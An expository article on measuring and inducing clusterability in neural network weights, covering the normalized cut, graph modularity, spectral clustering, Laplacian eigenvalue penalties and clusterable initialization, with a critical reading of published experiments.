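# Training penalties that make a neural network's weights separate into clusters

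## How a network becomes a graph and how separation is measured

An artificial neural network is a chain of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of neurons in the previous layer by numbers called weights, one for each connection, then adds them up and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. An ordinary loss depends only on the outputs, so it does not favour weights that separate into groups, and a trained network usually has connections from almost everywhere in one layer to almost everywhere in the next. Some researchers therefore add a penalty to the loss, a term that falls as the neurons form groups with strong connections within each group and weak ones between groups.

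The reasons for wanting such a network are mostly practical. Sun and Guyon (2023), in their survey *Modularity in Deep Learning*, point out that if different pieces of knowledge are stored in different parts of a network, an engineer can update or repair one part without changing the others. Parts could also be replaced or moved to another network, and new training would be less likely to overwrite old skills. Other researchers mainly want to understand what a network does. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, aim to interpret the parts of a model in isolation, which is feasible only if the parts hardly interact. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, add that large networks have too many neurons to examine one at a time, and that a single neuron rarely means much by itself.

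All of this requires that changing one part of the network has little effect on the rest. Weak connections between the parts are an obvious way to achieve this, and we can measure them from the weights alone, without running the network.

### The weight graph

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, and each edge can carry a number for its strength. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues turned trained networks into graphs. The simplest case is the multilayer perceptron, in which every neuron in a layer can connect to every neuron in the next. Each neuron becomes a node, including the input pixels and the output scores. Edges join neurons in adjacent layers and have no direction. An edge's strength is the absolute value of the weight between its two neurons, so weights of 0.5 and −0.5 give edges of equal strength. The graph leaves out biases, the constants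 that neurons add to their sums. It also leaves out any neuron that has lost all its connections to pruning, which sets small weights to zero during training.

A convolutional network, the classic design for images, needs a different choice of node. Filan and colleagues use its channels, each of which maps where some pattern occurs in the picture. A small grid of weights slides across an input channel to produce its contribution to an output channel. The edge between the two channels is weighted by the grid's L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. They also tried the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, and got essentially the same results. Where batch normalization (a step that rescales each channel) stands between two convolutional layers, they divide the weights by its running standard deviation and multiply them by its learned scale factor. They leave the input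 layer and the fully connected layers at the end out of the graph. Transformers, the networks behind language models, require further choices, which are described with the experiments on them.

A very small network is enough to show how the scores work. Let it have two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, two outputs, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and the weight matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

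Its weight graph has four nodes and four edges. Two strong edges join $x_1$ to $y_1$ and $x_2$ to $y_2$, and two weak edges join $x_1$ to $y_2$ and $x_2$ to $y_1$. The natural division puts $x_1$ and $y_1$ in one cluster and $x_2$ and $y_2$ in the other.

### Scoring a division

Write $A_{ij}$ for the strength of the edge between neurons $i$ and $j$, with zero where there is no edge. The degree of a neuron is the total strength of its edges, and the volume of a set of neurons $X$ is the sum of their degrees:

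$$d_i = \sum_j A_{ij}, \qquad \mathrm{vol}(X) = \sum_{i \in X} d_i .$$

In the example every neuron has degree 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, and each cluster has volume 2.

The simplest score for a division would be the cut, the total strength of the edges that run from a cluster to the neurons outside it. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, explains why this fails when nothing fixes the sizes of the groups. Putting every node in one group gives a cut of zero, and if one forbids that answer, the best division will often split off a single node. The normalized cut, or n-cut, deals with the problem by dividing each cluster's cut by its volume. For clusters $X_1, \dots, X_k$, with $\bar{X}_i$ standing for everything outside $X_i$,

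$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\mathrm{cut}(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)} .$$

A cluster of one neuron now contributes 1 to the sum, however weak its edges, because all of its edge weight leaves the cluster. In the example, each cluster has a volume of 2 and a total edge weight of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 leaving it. Each cluster therefore contributes 0.2 / 2 = 0.1, and the n-cut is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Low values mean good separation. Some texts halve the sum, so n-cuts from different papers are not always on the same scale.

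Filan and colleagues interpret the n-cut as a probability. Suppose we cut every edge in the middle, so that the neuron at each end keeps a stub, and we give each stub the strength of the whole edge. We then pick one of the $k$ clusters uniformly at random, and pick one of its stubs with probability proportional to the stub's strength. The probability that this stub belongs to an edge leaving the cluster is the n-cut divided by $k$. In the example, that is 0.2 / 2 = 0.1, so on average a tenth of the edge weight attached to a cluster leads out of it.

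If edge weight were spread without regard to $k$ clusters of equal volume, about $1 - 1/k$ of each cluster's edge weight would go to other clusters, and the n-cut would be about $k - 1$. Filan and colleagues mostly use 12 clusters, which gives a baseline of 11. Before training, their multilayer perceptrons, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4, and their small convolutional networks had n-cuts between 10.90 and 10.95, so both kinds of network start out almost entirely mixed.

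Graph modularity, written $Q$, builds a baseline into the score itself. Newman's idea is that a good division has fewer edges between groups than one would expect by chance, which is a stronger demand than having few. If the total edge weight is $m$ and a random graph keeps each node's degree, the expected weight between nodes $i$ and $j$ is $d_i d_j / 2m$. Soligo and colleagues write the score for the weights of a neural network as

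$$Q = \frac{1}{2m} \sum_{i,j} \left( A_{ij} - \frac{d_i d_j}{2m} \right) \delta_{ij},$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if the two neurons share a cluster and 0 otherwise. This amounts to the share of edge weight inside clusters minus the share that the degrees alone would predict. In the example $m$ is 2, and 1.8 of it lies inside the clusters, a share of 0.9. Each cluster holds half the total volume, so the expected share is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and $Q$ is 0.4. Two perfectly separated clusters of equal volume would reach only 0.5, which makes 0.4 a better result than it looks. A network left in one piece scores exactly zero.

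$Q$ comes from the study of social and biological networks and fits layered networks imperfectly. The random graph in the formula assigns an expected weight of 0.25 to the pair $x_1$ and $x_2$, although two neurons in the same layer of a perceptron cannot have an edge. When Soligo and colleagues used the Louvain algorithm, a standard method that searches for divisions with high $Q$, it produced groups that covered too few layers and cut across the direction in which the network processes information. They attribute this to the layered wiring and the many connections that fan out from each input.

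Golechha and colleagues prefer a score of their own, the clusterability score $C$. It applies to one weight matrix at a time, with its rows and columns sorted into $k$ matching groups:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j \text{ in the same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2} .$$

$C$ is the fraction of squared weight that lies inside clusters. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher values mean better separation. The value expected by chance is $1/k$ for $k$ equal clusters. They object to $Q$ because its usual form assumes that edges are either present or absent, and they want large weights to count disproportionately more than small ones. $C$ also takes little computation, and training can optimize it directly by gradient descent.

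Squaring has a cost, which the example makes plain. The squared weight inside the clusters is 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62 out of a total of 1.64, so $C$ is about 0.988. Ten per cent of the absolute weight crosses the boundary, but only 1.2 per cent of the squared weight does, and the same matrix therefore looks much better separated on $C$ than on the n-cut. The gap persists when the crossing weights change, as one can see by keeping each row's sum at 1 and varying them:

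| Crossing weight | Share of absolute weight that crosses | n-cut | Q | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.500 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.845 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.941 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.988 |
| 0 | 0% | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.000 |

The data determine which of the two percentages better describes how much the clusters depend on each other. If the two inputs vary independently and by equal amounts, $x_2$ accounts for 0.01 / 0.82 of the variance of $y_1$, which is the 1.2 per cent that $C$ leaves out. If the inputs instead rise and fall together, $x_2$ always supplies a tenth of $y_1$, in line with the n-cut. Many weak crossing weights can add up in this way, so a value of $C$ close to 1 is weaker evidence of separation than it seems. The scores also have loopholes, which a later section covers.

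### Finding the clusters

All these scores require a division of the network into clusters. Some methods fix one before training starts. Otherwise, one has to search for the division with the lowest n-cut, and there are too many divisions to check them all. A perceptron with 784 input pixels, four hidden layers of 256 neurons and 10 outputs has 1,818 nodes, which can be split into two groups in about $10^{547}$ ways. Finding the best division is NP-hard, so no known algorithm reliably does it in reasonable time. *A Comprehensive Survey on Spectral Clustering with Graph Structure Learning* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the requirement that a node either belongs to a cluster or does not. If membership may take any real value, standard linear algebra can solve the resulting problem quickly.

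The tool for this is the graph Laplacian. Let $D$ be the matrix with the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The Laplacian and its normalized form are

$$L = D - A, \qquad L_{\text{norm}} = D^{-1} L .$$

von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, derives the property that makes these matrices useful. Give every node $i$ a number $f_i$. Then

$$f^{\top} L f = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j} A_{ij} (f_i - f_j)^2 ,$$

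a quantity that stays small when strongly connected nodes have similar numbers. Giving all nodes the same number makes it zero, so the smallest eigenvalue is always 0. If the graph falls into two pieces with no edge between them, each piece can have its own number at no cost, and a second eigenvalue is 0 as well. In general the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of disconnected pieces, and small eigenvalues above zero belong to graphs that come apart easily.

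The eigenvalues of $L_{\text{norm}}$ in the example are 0, 0.2, 1.8 and 2. The second, 0.2, would be 0 if the crossing weights were 0. Its eigenvector gives +1 to $x_1$ and $y_1$ and −1 to $x_2$ and $y_2$, which matches the natural division. An eigenvalue has a gradient with respect to the weights, so a training penalty can act on it directly.

Spectral clustering turns this into a procedure. Filan and colleagues use the version that Shi and Malik published in 2000:

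1. Compute $L_{\text{norm}}$ and take the $k$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Each contains one number per neuron.
2. Describe each neuron by its $k$ numbers, one from each eigenvector, which makes it a point in a $k$-dimensional space.
3. Group the points with k-means, a standard algorithm that gathers points around $k$ centres.
4. Compute the n-cut of the resulting clusters.

In the example, $x_1$ and $y_1$ are both at the point (1, 1), and $x_2$ and $y_2$ are both at (1, −1), so the grouping step is trivial. Golechha and colleagues adapt the procedure to a single weight matrix. They scale the matrix by the degrees of its rows and columns, then use the scaled matrix's singular vectors to cluster the input and output neurons separately. Singular vectors are the counterpart of eigenvectors for a matrix whose rows and columns represent different things.

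The procedure may not find the best division, so the n-cut it returns is only an upper bound on the minimum. For two clusters, the second eigenvalue of $L_{\text{norm}}$ is a lower bound, because allowing real-valued membership cannot raise the minimum. Both bounds are 0.2 in the example, so no other division into two has a lower n-cut. In real networks the bounds generally differ.

### Absolute and relative clusterability

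Filan and colleagues call a network more clusterable in the absolute sense when its n-cut is lower. The n-cut alone can mislead, because the clustering algorithm can use any unevenness in the weights to find a lower cut. Pruning, for example, sets many weights to zero, and a matrix that is mostly zeros will show some clusters even if the zeros are placed at random.

To correct for this, they compare each network with shuffled copies of itself. They randomly shuffle the entries of every layer's weight matrix, which keeps the same weights in the layer but changes their arrangement. They then rebuild the graph, cluster it again and record its n-cut, and repeat this 50 times. In convolutional networks they shuffle the edges between channels instead. A network is relatively clusterable if its n-cut is lower than those of its shuffled copies. They express the difference as a p-value, which is just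 under 0.02 if the network has a lower n-cut than all 50 copies, and as a Z-score, the number of standard deviations between the network's n-cut and the copies' average.

The four entries of the 2×2 matrix can be arranged in six distinct ways. Two arrangements put the large weights on a diagonal and allow an n-cut of 0.2. The other four put both large weights in the same row or column, and their best two-way division has an n-cut of about 1.05. One shuffle in three therefore has the same n-cut as the original, so the matrix is too small for us to rule out chance as the reason its n-cut is low.

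*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier paper that *Clusterability in Neural Networks* superseded, separates the two notions experimentally at full scale. It used perceptrons with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, four clusters and 320 shuffles per network. Ten of the networks trained on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels, which they could not learn. Pruning lowered their average n-cut from 2.338 to 2.093, but their shuffled copies averaged 2.081, so the improvement came from the presence of zeros rather than their positions. Another ten networks trained on only 3,000 such images and memorized them. After pruning, these averaged 1.880 against 2.008 for their shuffled copies, and each network had a lower n-cut than all of its copies. In these experiments, the networks that learned something separated better than the values of their weights alone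 would predict.

Results on real images varied by dataset. All ten pruned networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, were more clusterable than all of their shuffled copies, as were seven of ten trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. On CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, only one of ten was, and five were less clusterable than all of their shuffled copies. Filan and colleagues got similar results with 4, 7, 10 and 12 clusters, but with 2 clusters no network trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST was significantly clusterable.

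However, statistically significant separation can still be weak. The MNIST networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, all had a lower n-cut than their 320 shuffled copies. Their average n-cut was 1.840, compared with 2.039 for the copies. Divided by the four clusters, these values mean that 46 per cent of the edge weight left its cluster in the trained networks, compared with 51 per cent in the shuffled copies. Networks like these are far from separating into clusters, and the penalties are meant to bring them closer. A penalty can also lower the n-cut just by making the weights sparser, and the shuffle comparison checks for this.

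When the clusters are fixed in advance, $C$ can be compared with a chance value of $1/k$, since shuffling a matrix leaves on average $1/k$ of its squared weight inside $k$ equal clusters. This is a weaker standard when an algorithm has searched for the clusters, because a search will find somewhat better than average divisions even in noise. Golechha and colleagues found a $C$ of about 0.6 for an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 and split in two by spectral clustering, against a chance value of 0.5. Part of that excess may come from the search.

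### Clusters and modules

None of these measurements takes into account what the neurons compute. If the two inputs in the 2×2 example always carry the same value, both clusters do identical work, but the n-cut is still 0.2 and $C$ is still 0.988. It therefore helps to distinguish clusters from modules. A cluster is a set of neurons that someone has grouped, either by using the weight graph or by assigning them directly. A module is a cluster that also performs an identifiable function largely on its own.

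The literature does not follow this usage consistently. Sun and Guyon find no agreed definition of modularity in deep learning, and they quote a remark comparing it to artistic beauty, which people value but cannot define. They attribute the confusion to the term covering several properties, such as limited interaction between parts, specialization, reusability and replaceability, of which authors typically keep only one or two. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* calls every cluster a module, as do Golechha and colleagues. Filan and colleagues use the term "clusterability" and say only that it gives hope that networks are "in some sense modular". Soligo and colleagues distinguish structural modularity, which concerns the density of connections, from functional modularity, which concerns independence and specialization in what the parts do.

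Showing that a cluster is a module requires a different kind of experiment, in which researchers switch off the cluster to see what the network can no longer do, or switch off everything else to see what it can still do. Golechha and colleagues did both with networks they had trained for a high $C$ and found that the clusters were no more specialized than those of ordinary networks. Sun and Guyon report a related result by Béna and Goodman, who joined two parallel subnetworks with an adjustable number of connections. The subnetworks took on different functions only when the connections between them were extremely sparse, and even a moderate number entangled them.

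## Penalizing Laplacian eigenvalues to lower the normalized cut

The n-cut is awkward to use as a training penalty. Its value belongs to one particular division of the network, and the best division can switch abruptly as the weights change. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, needs a quantity that changes smoothly and requires no search. The small eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian come close to this. In 2021, Filan and colleagues added three of them to the loss:

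$$\text{loss} = \text{task loss} + 0.1\,(\lambda_2 + \lambda_3 + \lambda_4),$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the $i$-th smallest eigenvalue of $L_{\text{norm}}$. The smallest, $\lambda_1$, is always 0 and needs no penalty. The n-cut itself plays no part in training, and they measured it only afterwards.

### Why small eigenvalues mean cheap cuts

Eigenvalues bound the n-cut from below. Take any division into $k$ clusters, and give cluster $X_j$ a vector $h_j$ whose entries are $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{vol}(X_j)}$ for the neurons in the cluster and 0 for all others. von Luxburg shows that $h_j^{\top} L h_j$ equals $\mathrm{cut}(X_j, \bar{X}_j)/\mathrm{vol}(X_j)$, so the n-cut is the sum of these $k$ terms. If we multiply each entry by the square root of its neuron's degree, the vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. A theorem by Ky Fan, which Brustad (2019) restates in *Total derivatives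 of eigenvalues and eigenprojections of symmetric matrices*, gives the smallest sum that any $k$ such vectors can reach. It is the sum of the $k$ smallest eigenvalues, and therefore

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1, \dots, X_k) \;\ge\; \lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_k .$$

However, lowering a lower bound achieves nothing if the n-cut stays where it is. The penalty also needs an upper bound, which the Cheeger inequalities provide. Let $\phi(S) = \mathrm{cut}(S, \bar{S})/\mathrm{vol}(S)$ be the share of a set's edge weight that leaves it. Choose $k$ separate sets of neurons so that the worst of their shares is as small as possible, and call that worst share $\rho(k)$. For two sets, the classical inequality is

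$$\frac{\lambda_2}{2} \;\le\; \rho(2) \;\le\; \sqrt{2\lambda_2}.$$

The proof of the upper bound also gives an algorithm, which sorts the neurons by their values in the second eigenvector, tries every place to split the sorted list in two, and keeps the split with the lowest normalized cut. When $\lambda_2$ is small, strongly connected neurons have similar values and end up close together in the list, so at least one split must have a low normalized cut. The bound needs its square root because $\lambda_2$ can be much smaller than the lowest normalized cut. On a long chain of $n$ neurons, the values can change in many tiny steps, so $\lambda_2$ shrinks roughly as $1/n^2$, while the lowest normalized cut shrinks only as $1/n$.

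Lee, Oveis Gharan and Trevisan (2011), in *Multi-way spectral partitioning and higher-order Cheeger inequalities*, proved the version for any number of sets:

$$\frac{\lambda_k}{2} \;\le\; \rho(k) \;\le\; O(k^2)\sqrt{\lambda_k}.$$

The $O(k^2)$ is a factor that grows at most as fast as $k^2$. Filan and colleagues cite this result for their penalty. It means that if the $k$-th eigenvalue is small enough, the network has $k$ weakly connected parts.

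In practice the guarantee is loose. A share cannot exceed 1, so the two-way upper bound is uninformative once $\lambda_2$ reaches 0.5. In the 2×2 example from the previous section, $\lambda_2$ is 0.2 and the inequality places $\rho(2)$ between 0.1 and 0.63, although the true value is 0.1. *Spectral bounds of multi-way Cheeger constants via cyclomatic number* (2024) notes that the bounds can become trivial for large $k$. Spectral clustering also may not find the best cut, even when a good one exists. von Luxburg describes a family of ladder-shaped graphs with some rungs missing, for which the unnormalized version of the algorithm cuts many rungs when cutting two edges would be enough. The inequalities are a reason to try the penalty, but only measurements can show whether it lowers the n-cut of a real network.

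### The gradient of an eigenvalue

To reduce an eigenvalue by gradient descent, we need to know how it responds to a change in the matrix. $L_{\text{norm}}$ is not symmetric, which complicates the calculation, so Filan and colleagues work with

$$L_{\text{sym}} = D^{-1/2} L D^{-1/2},$$

which is symmetric and has the same eigenvalues. Let $u$ be an eigenvector of length 1 with eigenvalue $\lambda$, so that $L_{\text{sym}} u = \lambda u$ and $\lambda = u^{\top} L_{\text{sym}} u$. A small change $dL_{\text{sym}}$ also changes $u$ by some $du$, which gives

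$$d\lambda = u^{\top} (dL_{\text{sym}})\, u + 2\, u^{\top} L_{\text{sym}}\, du = u^{\top} (dL_{\text{sym}})\, u + 2\lambda\, u^{\top} du .$$

Because $u$ keeps length 1, $du$ is perpendicular to $u$, so the last term is zero. This leaves $d\lambda = \sum_{i,j} u_i u_j \, (dL_{\text{sym}})_{ij}$. The derivative of $\lambda$ with respect to the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is therefore $u_i u_j$, and the matrix of these derivatives is the outer product $u u^{\top}$.

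The chain rule extends this to the weights. Off the diagonal, the entries of $L_{\text{sym}}$ are $-A_{ij}/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$. A change in one weight alters the entry for its own edge directly. It also alters the degrees of the two neurons at its ends, and with them every entry in those neurons' rows and columns. If we add up all these effects and write $f_i = u_i/\sqrt{d_i}$, most of the terms cancel:

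$$\frac{\partial \lambda}{\partial A_{ij}} = (f_i - f_j)^2 - \lambda\,(f_i^2 + f_j^2).$$

Since $A_{ij}$ is the absolute value of a weight, multiplying the derivative with respect to $A_{ij}$ by the weight's sign gives the derivative with respect to the weight. The first term is large when the eigenvector assigns the two neurons very different values, and gradient descent then weakens the edge. When the eigenvector assigns them nearly equal values, the second term dominates and gradient descent strengthens the edge.

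We can check both effects on the matrix with $a$ on the diagonal and $b$ off it, where $a$ is larger than $b$ and both are positive. Its second eigenvalue and the derivatives are

$$\lambda_2 = \frac{2b}{a+b}, \qquad \frac{\partial \lambda_2}{\partial a} = -\frac{2b}{(a+b)^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial \lambda_2}{\partial b} = \frac{2a}{(a+b)^2}.$$

At $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, the derivatives with respect to $a$ and $b$ are −0.2 and 1.8, so a gradient descent step shrinks the crossing weights nine times as much as it enlarges the weights inside the clusters. The derivative with respect to $b$ does not shrink as $b$ approaches zero, so the penalty can remove crossing weights almost entirely.

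The growth of $a$ is a slow side effect, but it matters because $\lambda_2$ depends only on the ratio of $b$ to $a$. Halving $b$ to 0.05 lowers $\lambda_2$ from 0.2 to about 0.105, and so does doubling $a$ to 1.8. Doubling $a$ reduces $x_2$'s share of the contribution to $y_1$, but $x_2$ still contributes as much as before. Filan and colleagues restrain one form of this by rescaling the weights into each hidden neuron to a fixed overall size after every step. A later section examines this measure and other loopholes.

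The formula in the paper's appendix appears to multiply the effects through the degrees by 1/4, where the calculation requires 1/2. On the 2×2 matrix, it gives derivatives of −0.6 and 1.4 instead of −0.2 and 1.8. Multiplying every weight by the same number leaves $\lambda_2$ unchanged, so the derivatives, each multiplied by its weight, must add up to zero. The correct ones do, since 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0, but those from the appendix add up to −0.4. Their signs are still right, so descent would separate these clusters with either formula, and code that uses automatic differentiation would avoid the error.

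### What fails when eigenvalues coincide

The derivation assumes that $\lambda$ has only one eigenvector, apart from its sign. If two eigenvalues are equal, any mixture of their eigenvectors is also an eigenvector, and different choices of $u$ give different outer products. This happens in the 2×2 matrix when $a = b$. Its two middle eigenvalues are $2b/(a+b)$ and $2a/(a+b)$, the smaller of which is $\lambda_2$, and both equal 1 when $a = b$. From there, raising $a$ lowers $\lambda_2$ by strengthening the diagonal clusters, and raising $b$ lowers it by strengthening the opposite pairing. The graph of $\lambda_2$ therefore has a ridge at $a = b$, where it is not differentiable. Brustad gives a similar example in which two eigenvalues, $\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$ and $-\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$, meet at the tips of two cones.

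A successful penalty would also lead to such ties. For example, a matrix connecting four inputs to four outputs, with weights of 0.7 on the diagonal and 0.1 elsewhere, has four equally separated clusters, and $\lambda_2$, $\lambda_3$ and $\lambda_4$ are all exactly 0.4. If we penalized only $\lambda_2$, the gradient would depend on which eigenvector the software returned. Near a tie, the gradient could also change direction sharply from one training step to the next.

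Penalizing the sum of the eigenvalues removes most of the difficulty. *Directional derivatives of the singular values of matrices* (Gracia, 2015) restates a theorem by Hiriart-Urruty and Ye that the sum of all the eigenvalues that coincide at a point is differentiable there, even when the individual eigenvalues are not. In the four-cluster example, $\lambda_2 + \lambda_3 + \lambda_4$ therefore has a well-defined gradient. The sum equals 1.2, which is also the n-cut of the four clusters, so the lower bound is exact here. Ties between eigenvalues can make the penalty used by Filan and colleagues non-differentiable only where $\lambda_4$ equals $\lambda_5$, because the sum then includes some of the tied eigenvalues but not all of them. The penalty also has kinks wherever a weight passes through zero, because it uses absolute values.

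### The experiment on small images

Filan and colleagues tested the penalty on MNIST digits shrunk from 28×28 to 7×7 pixels. The network was a multilayer perceptron with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, and had 251 nodes and about 12,000 weights in total. They trained ten networks with the penalty and ten without. Each network trained for ten epochs (passes through the data), then for ten more while pruning gradually removed 90 per cent of the weights. They measured the n-cut with 12 clusters before and after pruning, and compared each network with 50 shuffled copies. The table gives averages over ten runs. The fourth column divides the n-cut by 12 to give a probability, as in the previous section.

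| Penalty | Pruning | N-cut | Crossing probability | N-cut of shuffled copies | Runs below all 50 copies | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.020 | 84% | 10.035 ± 0.030 | 2 of 10 | 0.955 | 0.957 |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 59% | 7.43 ± 0.12 | 4 of 10 | 0.930 | 0.934 |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 74% | 8.14 ± 0.23 | 1 of 10 | 0.961 | 0.959 |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 46% | 6.31 ± 0.20 | 7 of 10 | 0.888 | 0.896 |

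Before pruning, the penalty lowered the n-cut from 10.02 to 8.93 without reducing accuracy. But the average n-cut of shuffled copies fell further, from 10.04 to 8.14, so the penalized networks were on average less clusterable than random arrangements of their own weights. The penalty had evidently made the weights more uneven in size, which lowers the n-cut of the copies too.

A penalty unrelated to clusters can have much the same effect. Filan and colleagues also trained larger perceptrons on full-size MNIST with L1 regularization, which penalizes the sum of the absolute weights. This lowered the unpruned n-cut from 10.02 to 9.06, with an average of 6.50 for the shuffled copies, and barely changed test accuracy. The networks differ in size, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the n-cut can fall by about 1 without any pressure towards clusters.

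The results after pruning are better evidence for the penalty. The average n-cut was 5.51 with the penalty and 7.11 without it. Seven of ten penalized networks had a lower n-cut than all of their shuffled copies, compared with four of ten unpenalized networks, but with so few runs that difference could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.37). The averages are more informative. The unpenalized networks averaged 0.32 below their shuffled copies and the penalized ones 0.80 below, so the penalty seems to have improved the arrangement of the weights by about 0.48. The other 1.12 of the 1.60 drop also appears in the shuffled copies, which suggests that it comes from the sizes of the weights that survived pruning.

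The clusters were still far from fully separate. With a crossing probability of 46 per cent, almost half of the edge weight attached to a typical cluster led out of it, so nobody could study or replace one cluster while ignoring the rest.

Part of the shortfall may come from a mismatch between the penalty, which covers the eigenvalues relevant to four clusters, and the n-cut, which uses twelve. Suppose training had split a network into four disconnected pieces of equal volume, with edge weight spread evenly within each piece. If each piece were then divided into three equal clusters, two thirds of every cluster's edge weight would go to other clusters, for an n-cut of 12 × 2/3 = 8. A network with perfect four-way separation could therefore have a higher n-cut than the pruned networks here. An n-cut with four clusters would have tested the penalty more directly, but the published results for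 this experiment include only the n-cut with twelve.

Filan and colleagues write that "little accuracy is lost" and that the penalized networks are more clusterable in both absolute and relative terms, but these two claims hold at different stages of the experiment. Before pruning, the penalty did not affect accuracy, but the networks were less clusterable than their shuffled copies. After pruning, they were more clusterable than their shuffled copies, but test accuracy was 0.896, compared with 0.934 without the penalty. The share of misread digits therefore rose from 6.6 to 10.4 per cent, an increase of more than half. Training accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 0.930 to 0.888. An ordinary unpruned network misread 4.3 per cent of the test digits, so the penalty and pruning together more than doubled the errors.

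### Clusterable initialization

The same paper describes a cheaper method, which changes the weights once before training and then leaves the loss alone. Filan and colleagues give each hidden neuron one of $c$ tags at random. They multiply every weight between neurons with different tags by a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and every weight between neurons with the same tag by

$$1 + (1-\beta)(c-1).$$

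With random tags, about $1/c$ of the weights join neurons with the same tag, and the formula keeps the average absolute weight in a layer unchanged. For perceptrons, $c = 10$ and $\beta = 0.6$, so weights between neurons with different tags are multiplied by 0.6 and weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. This raises the share of edge weight within tags from about 10 to 46 per cent. Input pixels and outputs have no tags.

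The next table compares networks that started this way with ordinary ones. The perceptrons have four hidden layers of 256 neurons. One convolutional network is small, with three convolutional layers, and the other is a version of VGG-16, which is much deeper. Values are averages over five runs.

| Network and data | Pruning | N-cut, ordinary start | N-cut, clustered start | Shuffled copies of the clustered networks | Clustered runs below all 50 copies | Test accuracy, ordinary / clustered |
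|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | No | 10.024 | 8.718 | 10.065 | 5 of 5 | 0.980 / 0.979 |
| Perceptron, MNIST | Yes | 8.880 | 5.750 | 9.200 | 5 of 5 | 0.984 / 0.983 |
| Perceptron, Fashion-MNIST | No | 9.884 | 8.746 | 10.022 | 5 of 5 | 0.891 / 0.892 |
| Perceptron, Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 8.687 | 6.265 | 9.065 | 5 of 5 | 0.894 / 0.893 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | No | 10.687 | 10.528 | 10.658 | 5 of 5 | 0.992 / 0.991 |
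| Small convolutional, MNIST | Yes | 10.462 | 10.148 | 10.001 | 0 of 5 | 0.993 / 0.993 |
| Small convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | No | 10.643 | 10.574 | 10.662 | 5 of 5 | 0.922 / 0.921 |
| Small convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 10.377 | 10.357 | 10.034 | 0 of 5 | 0.922 / 0.923 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | No | 8.189 | 8.213 | 3.905 | 0 of 5 | 0.882 / 0.898 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Yes | 8.133 | 8.212 | 3.582 | 0 of 5 | 0.909 / 0.902 |

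The simpler method worked better in perceptrons than the eigenvalue penalty had. On MNIST with pruning, it lowered the n-cut from 8.88 to 5.75, which reduces the crossing probability from 74 to 48 per cent, and accuracy changed by only a tenth of a percentage point. Shuffled copies of these networks averaged 9.20 and shuffled copies of ordinary networks averaged 9.18, so nearly all of the improvement came from the arrangement of the weights, whereas most of the eigenvalue penalty's effect came from their sizes. The experiments used different networks and images, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the evidence for the simpler method is stronger.

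One limitation is that the tags are random, so the clusters reflect nothing about the digits or clothes in the pictures. Training may have preserved part of an arrangement that was there from the start.

Convolutional networks gained little or nothing. In the small ones, the unpruned n-cut fell by at most 0.16. All ten had lower n-cuts than their shuffled copies, compared with one of ten after an ordinary start, so the effect was real but tiny, and after pruning none of the ten did. The VGG networks had slightly higher n-cuts than with an ordinary start, and their shuffled copies had n-cuts less than half as large.

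Filan and colleagues also gave these networks a milder start, using $\beta = 0.8$, which initially puts only about 28 per cent of the edge weight within tags, compared with 46 per cent in the perceptrons. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference comes from the architecture and how much from the milder start. Their conclusion says that regularization also failed to induce clusterability in convolutional networks, but the paper reports no measurements for a convolutional network trained with the eigenvalue penalty.

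### Computing cost and later work

Filan and colleagues chose such a small network because computing eigenvalues was slow. The penalty needs new eigenvectors whenever the weights change, and twenty epochs of training on 60,000 images in batches of 128 take about 9,400 steps. Standard methods for finding all of a matrix's eigenvalues take time proportional to the cube of its size, so with them a step on the 1,818-node perceptron described in the previous section would take about 380 times as long as one on the 251-node network. But only a few of the smallest eigenvalues matter, and iterative methods can find those with less work.

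In a footnote, Filan and colleagues attribute most of the method's heavy compute use to a coding problem they noticed only when the paper was ready to publish. The size of their experiment is therefore weak evidence of how far the method could scale, and they did not add a larger test.

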